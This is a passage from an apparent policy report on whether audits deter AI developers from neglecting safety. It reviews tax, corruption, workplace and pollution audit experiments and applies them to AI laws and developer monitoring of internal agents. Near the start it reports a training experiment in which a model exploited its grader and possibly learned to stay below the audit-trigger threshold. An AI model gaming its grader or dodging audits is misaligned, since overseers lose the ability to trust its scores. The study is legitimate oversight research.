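| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5%, score corrected without a fine | 0 | 68.0% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines. Increasing the audit chance tenfold, from 2% to 20%, raised the preference rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, and the further increase to 20% added little.

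Rare audits with large fines clearly reduced how much the model exploited the grader, but its answers were hardly any better. Without audits, the better graders did not confirm 41% of the improvement in the model's score. With a 2% audit rate, that share fell to 20%.

Wang and colleagues also tested audits aimed at suspicious answers, those that the main grader scored much higher than a second grader did. Per audit, these worked about as well as random ones. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which may mean the model was learning to avoid audits. But the difference from random audits was small enough to be due to chance.

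This is weak evidence about companies. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they learned from penalties they had already received, but a company can read the law and change its plans before its first audit. Even at a 2% audit rate, each training run included about 6,000 audits, whereas a developer in Illinois will have one a year. The training method also accounts for part of the result, because a few enormous fines can dominate a model's updates and make its training erratic. A company's board would not react to a fine that way. The researchers make no causal claim about real regulators.

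### How a weak safety standard can backfire

Penalties also need a standard to enforce, and a weak standard can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If the regulator sets a low safety minimum for the second company alone, the first may put less effort into safety because it knows the second must make up the difference.

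In a simple version, each unit of safety brings in $4 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally. The cost to each company, in millions of dollars, is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than the $2 million per unit it receives. The product then has two units of safety, and each company makes a profit of $3 million.

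Now the regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 1.6 units. The creator can add nothing and let the second company do all the work. The creator's half of the revenue is then $3.2 million, more than it made before, and the final product is less safe.

| Minimum for the adapting company | Added by the creator | Added by the adapting company | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
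| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 |

At a minimum of 2.5, the second company would lose money if it did all the work, so the creator has to contribute enough to keep the second company in business. Another solution is to regulate both companies. If the creator must add at least one unit, the minimum of 1.6 no longer does damage. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

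The backfiring result holds only if the creator would invest in safety without regulation and the adapting company makes a profit. The basic model also treats safety as a single quantity to which both companies add, but a company that builds a medical chatbot may be unable to repair a dangerous ability in the underlying model. The laws in Illinois, California and New York regulate the creators of frontier models, so the basic model does not predict that these laws will backfire. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that penalties are strict enough that companies always meet the minimum. A $3 million fine would not ensure that they do if compliance cost more.

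## What have experiments with tax audits found?

Tax authorities can test deterrence directly because they deal with thousands of similar people and firms. They can audit some at random, or threaten them with an audit, and compare their later tax returns with everyone else's. Most of these experiments have involved individuals and small businesses, which limits how far the results apply to companies the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

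### Threatening an audit

In January 1995, Minnesota's tax department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their tax since the previous year with the change in a control group that got no letter.

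Among people with incomes up to $100,000, the threat raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, or about 6% in each case. The sample contained unusually many business owners and people on low incomes. After Coleman reweighted it to match the state's population, the increase in tax was $41 and no longer statistically significant. The balance people still owed when they filed, a more precise measure, did rise significantly.

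Most of the response came from people with an opportunity to cheat. Taxpayers who had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments, because no employer withheld it, paid $186 more. Everyone else below the $100,000 line paid $36 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found no statistically significant effect among people who had no such income and paid no instalments.

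Among people with incomes over $100,000, however, Slemrod and colleagues found that reported tax fell sharply relative to the control group. The size of the fall is very uncertain, because high incomes vary a lot from year to year. Coleman's analysis found an average fall of $288, with a standard error of almost $2,500, so the average alone doesn't show whether the letters reduced reported tax. A test that is less sensitive to extreme values did find a negative effect.

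An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), suggests that an audit can work as a negotiation, in which a wealthy taxpayer with a good adviser may treat the return as an opening bid. If an auditor is certain to come and push the figure up, the taxpayer has a reason to start low. A frontier developer resembles these taxpayers more than it resembles a shopkeeper, because it has lawyers and its obligations leave room for interpretation. If it knew an audit was coming, it might read its own safety framework as narrowly as possible and wait for the auditor to object.

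*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) analysed a much larger experiment, which Chile's tax authority ran with 445,734 firms. The authority sent about 102,000 of them a letter saying that it had selected them for analysis and could summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. The median value-added tax (VAT) that these firms declared rose by about 12% compared with firms that got no letter. The effect faded and had disappeared after about 15 months.

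Other firms received a letter appealing to the social norm of paying tax, or one about new features on the authority's website. Neither letter raised payments markedly, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than simply hearing from the authority. But the authority had not made audits more likely, and Pomeranz warns that empty threats could eventually damage its credibility. Five or six frontier developers could spot an empty threat more easily, because they could soon find out whether any of them had been audited.

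### Does the stated probability matter?

In the standard economic model, a 50% chance of an audit deters more than a 25% chance. But a threat could also deter people who react to the word "audit" and ignore the odds.

In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019) report an experiment with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Every firm got a letter, so the researchers could isolate the effect of particular messages. Some letters gave the chance that the authority would audit that year's return within the next three years, and the penalty that evaders paid. To vary these figures without lying, the researchers calculated them from random samples of 50 similar firms. One firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8%, while a similar firm read 15%.

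Adding these statistics raised tax payments by about 7% in the first year. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. Firms that read of a higher chance of an audit or a heavier penalty did not pay more than the others. A later survey found that the statistics had lowered firms' estimates of the chance of an audit, which should have led them to pay less according to the standard model.

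The authority also wrote to a separate group of firms that it had picked for possible audits. It told some that their chance of an audit was 25% and others that it was 50%. The higher figure made no difference in this group either.

Bergolo and colleagues conclude that audits may work like scarecrows, by causing fear that has little to do with the actual risk. But fear of audits may not explain the whole increase in payments. A letter that described the public services lost to evasion, and gave no information about audits, raised payments by 5.1% in the first year and had a negligible effect in the second.

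Employees in Denmark did respond to the probability of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authority divided a large group of employees into thirds. A month before the 2008 filing deadline, it sent one third a letter saying it would certainly audit them and another third a letter saying it would audit half of their group. The rest received no letter. Danish taxpayers receive a return that the authority has already filled in, and they can correct it. Among those who got no letter, 13.4% changed their net income. Receiving a letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through corrections that increased the tax due. The letter promising a certain audit had about twice the effect of the one giving a 50% chance.

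The two results are compatible if people treat a certain audit differently from a possible one but pay little attention to the exact odds. The Danish study compared audit probabilities of 50% and 100%, whereas the Uruguayan letters never promised a certain audit. The Danish study also differed in that its letters went only to employees, and the researchers measured how many people made corrections because the amounts varied too much to give a clear answer.

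If an AI developer reacted as the Uruguayan firms did, raising the chance that auditors examine its access controls from 25% to 50% would add almost no deterrence, while making that check certain might add a lot. A company with a large legal department may weigh the odds more carefully than the owner of a small firm. But experience alone doesn't seem to make firms weigh them carefully, since the Uruguayan firms had been registered with the tax authority for an average of 15 years.

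### Income that someone else has reported

The Danish study's main lesson, about where people cheat, comes from its first stage. In 2007, inspectors set out to audit a random half of about 42,800 taxpayers, without warning them or telling them they were part of a study. They examined every item on each return, which used 21% of the tax authority's audit resources that year.

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of all income directly to the tax authority, which economists call third-party reporting. Tax inspectors found that people evaded tax on only 0.3% of this income, compared with 37% of income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The published version of the study, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), revised the second figure but found the same contrast. Self-reported income made up about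 5% of the total but 87% of the evasion that inspectors detected, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. The true share of evasion may be higher, because undeclared cash leaves little evidence for inspectors to find.

Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes pay their taxes because they are unable to cheat successfully, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they would be willing to cheat. This helps explain why Americans mostly pay what they owe, even though the US audit rate and penalty alone make the expected cost of evading a dollar of tax less than two cents. If the tax authority already has the employer's report, a computer can compare it with the return without anyone visiting the taxpayer. Detection is then nearly certain, and the expected cost rises to almost $1.20, the tax plus the penalty.

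Records can deter even if the authority never collects them. Under VAT, a firm that buys from another firm wants a receipt because it can deduct the cost from its tax bill. Both firms then have a record of the sale. In Chile, most of these records were kept in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit. Consumers cannot deduct anything, so they lack this reason to ask for a receipt. Pomeranz found the threat letters had a much weaker effect on sales between firms than on sales to consumers. This suggests firms were already hiding fewer of the sales that their buyers had recorded.

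In a second experiment, the Chilean authority warned half of 5,600 very small firms suspected of evasion that an audit was coming. VAT payments rose among the warned firms' suppliers but not among their customers. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, and the result covers only the trading partners of those it audited. A firm that expects an audit wants proper receipts for what it buys, and its supplier then has to declare the sale. AI developers could face similar pressure from their customers. A bank that expects its regulator to ask about the AI model it uses will want evidence from the company that built it.

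The suspected firms had been subject to these record-keeping rules all along, but the rules had not made them report honestly. Pomeranz stresses that the records deter evasion only if an auditor might compare them. Firms can respond strongly when the tax authority shows that it has already compared them. In Uganda, Almunia, Henning and colleagues sent firms letters that listed mismatches between their past VAT returns and those of their trading partners (*Leveraging Trading Networks to Improve Tax Compliance*, 2023). The share of returns that firms corrected rose by 22 percentage points, from 1.8%.

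For an AI developer, the counterpart of third-party reporting would be a record that someone outside the company holds and sends to the auditor or regulator. Some parts of a developer's work could produce such records, and others could not:

| What the auditor wants to know | Who else could report it |
|---|---|
| How much computing power went into a model | The cloud company that rented out the machines |
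| What dangerous abilities the model has | An outside evaluator that sends its results straight to the regulator |
| Whether the model has caused an incident | Customers, or victims such as Hugging Face |
| Whether monitors cover all internal AI agents | Nobody outside the company |
| How carefully staff review alerts | Nobody outside the company |

Third-party records are most reliable when the two sides want opposite things, as a VAT-paying buyer and seller do. A cloud company has a reason to count every hour of computing, because it charges by the hour. But it may also own shares in the developer, and some developers run their own data centres. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

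If developers behave like Danish taxpayers, shortfalls will be most common in work that no outsider can see, such as monitoring internal agents, and auditors should spend most of their time on that work. The gaps that METR found at Anthropic were of this kind, since no customer or cloud company was likely to know about them.

Employees could partly fill the role of a third party. Pomeranz cites a theory that large firms evade less tax because any of their many employees might inform the government. The smaller Chilean firms responded more strongly to the threat letter, as the theory predicts, although this may be partly because more of them sold directly to consumers. A frontier developer has many employees who could report a neglected safeguard, but only if they know about it and feel safe reporting it.

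The comparison with income is also limited because third parties cannot report on safety as precisely as an employer can report a salary. A cloud company can count the operations in a training run, but it cannot judge whether the developer's safety tests were any good.

### After an audit

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used a UK programme of random audits, covering more than 53,000 returns, to test whether an audit changes what people report in later years. Audited people reported more tax for five years afterwards, and this extra tax made up 60–65% of the total revenue from the audits.

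Only people whose returns contained errors responded to the audits, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. Advani and colleagues attribute this to what the tax authority learns from an audit. Once it knows what someone earns in rent, it will notice if the figure suddenly falls. An AI auditor who has mapped a developer's monitoring system could likewise notice if the system's coverage shrank. But developers change their systems constantly, so the auditor's knowledge would probably be out of date within months.

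In Denmark, the unannounced audits raised the net income that people reported the following year by an average of 2,554 kroner (about $500), or 45% of the amount the audits had uncovered. Almost all of the increase was in self-reported income. The threat letters had little effect on employees audited the year before, perhaps because they already expected close attention.

A 2018 study of random audits in the United States, by Jason DeBacker and colleagues, also found that taxpayers reported more income for several years afterwards. In 2024 William Boning and colleagues used such audits to estimate how much the US government gains from auditing people at different incomes. Each dollar spent on audits initially raised an average of $2.17, and the later change in taxpayers' reporting brought in at least three times as much as the audit itself. A dollar spent on additional audits of the top 10%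 of earners yielded more than $12 in total, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Boning and colleagues concluded that raising revenue through audits reduces welfare less than raising it through the other policies they considered.

If the same held for AI developers, uncovering faults would account for less than half of an audit's value. But the ratio is specific to tax, where people face much the same choice every year. It also measures only the effect on people who have been audited, not any effect on people who merely fear an audit.

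Less thorough audits can have the opposite effect. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared face-to-face audits of self-employed Americans with audits by post. Audits by post made up about 85% of US income tax audits of individuals in 2023. They cost an average of $564 each, while face-to-face audits cost $6,418. The study followed about 17,000 audited taxpayers and 360,000 others. The table shows how the audited taxpayers' reported tax changed compared with that of similar people who were not audited.

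| Type of audit | Began before the next year's return | Began after the next year's return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Up 42% | Up 21% |
| By post | Down 3%, then 6% the year after | Up 26% |

The authority had chosen these people because of their risk, so Beer and colleagues used more than 200 variables to find a suitable comparison group. They could not establish why early audits by post backfire, but differences in the tax issues under review do not explain it. Perhaps people don't take audits by post seriously. In a survey of people who had been audited this way, most said they had never been audited.

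A laboratory experiment offers another explanation. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of hidden income that an audit detected. Audits that detected a lot made participants more honest afterwards, while those that detected little made them less honest. People therefore learn something from an audit about *d*, the chance that an audit finds a fault. If auditors read an AI developer's documents and miss a gap that its engineers know about, the engineers have less reason to fear the next audit. METR's visit to Anthropic should have given engineers there more reason to fear the next one.

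In some laboratory experiments, participants report less income straight after any audit. Beer and colleagues note, however, that studies of real taxpayers generally find that audits increase reported income. Economists call the drop in the laboratory the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no second shell would land in the same place. The participants' belief that one audit makes the next less likely is usually mistaken in the laboratory, but it would be correct under a yearly audit, as in Illinois.

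An audit's effect also seems to vary with firm size. Agostini, Atal and Repetto, in *Small Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits*, found that audits of micro and small firms in Chile affected the smallest firms most, with effects on those firms lasting up to a year. These audits were not random either.

Evidence on large companies is scarcer. In 2015 DeBacker and colleagues found that US corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit and then sharply cut back. This is how a company would behave if it expected a break between audits and then thought another was due. The tax authority had not picked the corporations at random, and aggressive tax avoidance can be legal. But large corporations, like frontier developers, have professional staff who can track when auditors are likely to return.

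### Staying below the threshold

A company can also avoid strict audits by staying too small to qualify for them. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms with more than €6 million in yearly revenue. In 2018 Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below that threshold. A firm can stay below it by hiding sales or by limiting its growth.

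The clustering was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail. In Chile, by contrast, the threat of an audit had less effect on sales with a paper trail. The reason may be that Chilean firms already declared most of those sales, so the letter could do little to increase reporting. The Spanish unit had more staff to compare records, which made it most threatening to firms whose records could reveal evasion.

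AI laws also contain thresholds. A company just under Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold could delay a few contracts until January to avoid a year of audits, but doing this for long would be costly for a fast-growing company. The leading developers' revenues are far above the threshold.

The computing threshold may be easier to avoid than the revenue threshold. A developer could end a training run just below 10²⁶ operations and lose little performance. It could also undercount its operations, because it counts them itself unless a cloud company reports them, whereas outside accountants usually check a large company's revenue.

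The FRONTIER Act would give developers another threshold to stay below, because its strictest audits would depend partly on how much they spend on AI development. A developer just above the threshold could try to classify some of that spending as something else.

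## What have random audits and inspections outside tax found?

Governments also audit public spending and inspect workplaces and factories. Some choose whom to visit by lottery, which lets researchers measure the effect much as they did with random tax audits. In some studies, researchers also measured the damage themselves, for instance by digging holes in a road to see how much gravel was in it, so the results don't depend on what the auditors noticed. Most of the studies vary how likely an audit is, or compare audited and unaudited organisations. None compares the same number of audits with and without warning.

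### Roads in Java

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were each about to surface a dirt road, typically with a government grant of about $8,800, more than a village there normally spent in a year. Some of this money often went missing because officials could bill the project for gravel that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce these losses. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, containing just under half of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

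After the villages finished building, engineers dug ten holes in each road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected one. Estimates of the difference range from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the lowest is not distinguishable from zero. Olken's preferred estimate is about 8 points.

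The threat of an audit alone seems to have had this effect. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to prove that they were serious, and visited all the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. The audits had no greater effect in the villages visited early. This is fairly direct evidence of deterrence, but the villages knew the audits were coming, and a letter had told them what the auditors would look at.

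The chance of an audit was 100%, so money must have still gone missing because *d* or *S* was low. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half of the villages kept their spending ledger incorrectly, and 38% broke the rules on tenders. A missing receipt looks suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutors rarely charged village officials. Public embarrassment was a more realistic penalty, because the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. The threat of an audit worked best on village heads who faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in their villages when an audit was certain.

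Officials may also have found another way to benefit. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not whom the officials had hired. Olken suspects that the jobs partly replaced the stolen money, since officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled work. But he cannot rule out that nervous officials hired people they trusted.

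Villagers were a weaker check than auditors. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total losses hardly changed. Less wage money went missing, perhaps because workers came to the meetings to defend their pay, but theft of materials did not fall.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the experiment in a 2020 paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that involving villagers reduced losses only where no audit was coming. They argue that credible official monitoring can discourage people from doing their own. If this applied to AI companies, an outside audit might make employees less inclined to look for problems themselves, which would offset part of its benefit.

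### Raising the risk in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery since 2003, using the same machine as a popular national lottery. Auditors spend about two weeks in each municipality, starting within days of the draw, and headquarters decides which projects they examine. Mayors therefore can't predict whether they will be audited, and they get little notice if they are.

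Litschig and Zamboni designed an experiment with the agency (*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, 2018). In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities by lot and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. Each therefore had a 25% chance of being audited that year, compared with about 5% for municipalities elsewhere. The researchers then examined the auditors' findings in three areas of local government.

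| Area | Problems at the usual risk | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | 32% of purchases showed evidence of corruption | Down about 15 percentage points |
| Basic health care | 50% of households got fewer visits from health workers than the rules require | None detected |
| Cash benefits | 14% of households received the wrong amount for their income | None detected |

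The chance of an audit rose by the same amount in all three areas, so something else must explain the difference. Litschig and Zamboni point to the severity of the sanction and the quality of the evidence. An official who rigs a purchase can go to prison, and auditors can give prosecutors the documents that the law requires at every step. A health worker who doesn't turn up can at most lose the job. If patients complain that the clinic was closed, the staff can deny it, and an auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. Cash benefits had few problems to begin with, probably because neighbours and local administrators can easily see how many children a family has and roughly how well off it is.

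Some of a developer's safety work resembles the purchasing because it should leave records, such as a second person's approval of each download of a model's weights. Other work is harder to check afterward, as it was with whether the clinic was open last March. An auditor would have similar trouble establishing whether staff thought hard about an alert before closing it.

The results have some weaknesses. The agency audited only 30 of the high-risk municipalities, and the estimate for health visits is too imprecise to rule out either an improvement or a decline of 21 percentage points. The corruption figures come from the auditors, so the fall may mean that officials became better at hiding corruption. But the fall also appears in violations that are almost impossible to hide, such as using a purchasing procedure that admits too few bidders. Officials could also have moved their corruption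 to funds that the agency does not audit, or waited until the year was over. The researchers found no sign of this in spending patterns but could not test it directly.

Even so, the extra audits were probably worth the money. Raising the audit risk for all 120 municipalities took 24 more audits than usual, at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. Litschig and Zamboni estimate that this saved $6 million, cautiously assuming that only a tenth of the money involved in corruption was stolen or wasted.

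### After the auditors leave

Because the Brazilian lottery has picked some municipalities more than once, it also gives evidence on specific deterrence. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities having a repeat audit with others having their first. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer corrupt acts. Mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored food, did not differ measurably between the two groups.

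This is the opposite of the bomb-crater effect seen in some tax laboratories, even though the rules exempted a municipality from several lotteries after an audit. Avis and colleagues think that mayors who had been audited raised their estimate of the risk. The agency held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, so nobody could calculate the chance of an audit over a four-year term.

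Mayors also responded to audits of neighbouring municipalities. Each additional neighbour audited reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in places with local television. Where there was no local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect. Avis and colleagues cite a political blog's report that one mayor was seen leaving town in a small plane after hearing on the radio that police had arrested a neighbouring mayor. Frontier developers would easily hear about each other's audits, so the first severe penalty might affect all of them.

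Mayors mostly feared legal penalties. An audit raised the chance of a later police operation or conviction for corruption by about 20%. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to legal penalties, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors or to mayors worrying about re-election. In the model, increasing legal penalties by 10% would cut corruption by about 9.8%. Increasing the chance of an audit by 10% would cut it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last term.

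Local civil servants seem to have reacted less to audits than mayors did. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found short-run improvement only in civil servants' management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This matters for a company where the chief executive fears a bad audit report but a junior engineer decides whether to switch on a monitor.

Puerto Rico, by contrast, audits its municipalities on a predictable schedule. According to Litschig and Zamboni's summary of a study by Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues, audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run compared with audits shortly after one. By the next round of audits, the difference had disappeared. So a predictable audit can deter strongly if it comes when a bad result would hurt the audited party most. For an AI developer, that might be the month before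 a major release.

### Safety inspections at work

Workplace inspections are more like AI safety audits than audits of public money are, since their purpose is to prevent accidents. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian firms in dangerous industries that safety inspectors had picked at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. Injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26% after an inspection, according to a US Department of Labor review of the study.

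The inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate rather than strong, because the researchers didn't have the full list from which the inspectors drew the firms. They had to choose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics.

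A larger study avoided this problem. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of them, with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

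*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate for the same programme, a 9% reduction in serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 avoided per inspection. Part of the gap may arise because inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery within three years of the draw, and the foundation's figure is not corrected for this. An inspection cost OSHA $3,400 on average, so even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection, each injury avoided cost the agency about $4,250.

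Both studies measure what happens after an inspection. If the possibility of inspection made all the firms more careful, including the comparison firms, the studies would miss that part of the benefit. Some of the improvement may also have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that firms hadn't noticed, which would be useful but isn't deterrence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to undergo yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

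*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many pollution audit reports were false. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently didn't take them all. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

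The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

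False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants.

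The auditors didn't know which of their readings somebody would check, but factories in both groups still arranged their audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on the day. The repeat readings were used to grade the auditors, and the regulator didn't receive them in a form it could use to punish a particular plant. Pollution still fell, presumably because the factories realised that a true reading would now reach a regulator with the power to act on it. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

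Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from taking money from the factory. Repeat readings would do little if factories could still choose their auditor, because auditors known to be lenient would still attract business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

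### Why doubling the inspections did so little

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors, and the same four economists tested whether more visits would help. In an experiment run alongside the first and published in 2018, the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not measurably fall.

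The economists blamed the way the extra inspections were targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected of being very dirty and visited many of the others less than once a year. The extra random visits mostly went to plants that were clean or only moderately over the limit, and they turned up fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues had shown that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over it could expect little more than a warning, so doubling *p* added little to its expected penalty. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

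Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. They could estimate this only because OSHA had chosen workplaces at random for years, which let them fairly compare inspected and uninspected workplaces of every kind.

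Risk-based selection requires information about where the risk is. Gujarat's regulator had dealt with the same factories for years, and OSHA had injury records. An auditor new to an AI company has less information, so the loss from choosing at random would be smaller at first and would grow as the auditor learned where problems tend to occur.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

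How predictable the audit was does not explain which programmes worked.

| Study | What changed | What the audited party could not foresee | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken, Indonesia | Audit chance from 4% to 100% | The exact date | Missing money down about 8 points |
| Litschig and Zamboni, Brazil | Audit chance from 5% to 25% | Whether it would come | Less corruption in purchasing, no change detected in health care |
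| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat audits | Who chose, paid and checked the auditors | Which of the auditor's readings engineers would repeat | False reports down 80%, less pollution |
| Gujarat inspections | Number of visits doubled | When an extra visit would come | Little |

The most predictable audit here, in Indonesia, clearly reduced theft, while the extra random inspections in Gujarat achieved very little. Surprise was evidently not enough by itself. These programmes differ in too many ways to prove that it is useless, though, and the Indonesian villages went from almost no risk of an audit to the certainty of one. The audits that worked led to penalties people cared about, examined measurable things, and came from auditors who had little to lose by reporting the truth. It also helped if other people heard the results.

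The condition on penalties is far from met for frontier developers. A Brazilian official who rigged a contract risked prison, and a Gujarati factory risked losing its electricity. A developer in Illinois risks a fine of at most $3 million per violation. The company also pays the fine, whereas in Brazil and Indonesia much of the threat was to individuals. The company would decide whether an executive who approved a shortcut lost a bonus or a job. The European Commission's powers are closer to those of Gujarat's regulator.

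The people who administer penalties can also undermine them. Litschig and Zamboni describe an Indian scheme in which a charity recorded whether nurses turned up at randomly selected clinics. Absences fell at first, but within 18 months the scheme had stopped working because the officials running it had undermined it.

An auditor can count how many agent sessions a developer's monitors covered, or test whether an alarm goes off, about as objectively as an engineer can measure gravel. The quality of a risk assessment is much harder to score. Researchers could use injury claims to see whether inspections in California made anyone safer, because hazardous workplaces have several serious injuries a year and there are thousands of them. With five or six developers and accidents that may happen once or never, nobody could tell from the accident record whether the audits were working.

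Publicity is the easiest condition for developers to meet, because Illinois will require them to publish redacted audit reports and the press follows these companies closely. But few of an AI company's customers could judge a finding about gaps in its agent monitoring, whereas villagers understood what stolen gravel meant.

The laws most resemble Gujarat's failed audit system in letting the audited company hire the auditor, which may compromise the auditor's independence. Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act have this feature. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result would prevent only the most blatant deals. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who have worked inside the companies, so those evaluators too could fear not being asked back. In the EU, the Commission would evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

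Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy in full. The state had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and probably far fewer organisations could competently audit a frontier developer, so random assignment would have few auditors to choose from. Paying them from a common fund would be simpler. Random re-checks would also be feasible if the federal official who could order extra assessments under the FRONTIER Act chose some reports by lot. Neither the developer nor its auditor would know in advance which reports would be re-checked. If five developers each received two reports a year, re-checking 20% of them, as in Gujarat, would take two extra assessments a year. A second team could draw its own sample from the same logs and see whether it reached the same result.

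## Do parties who expect an audit become safer or only look safer?

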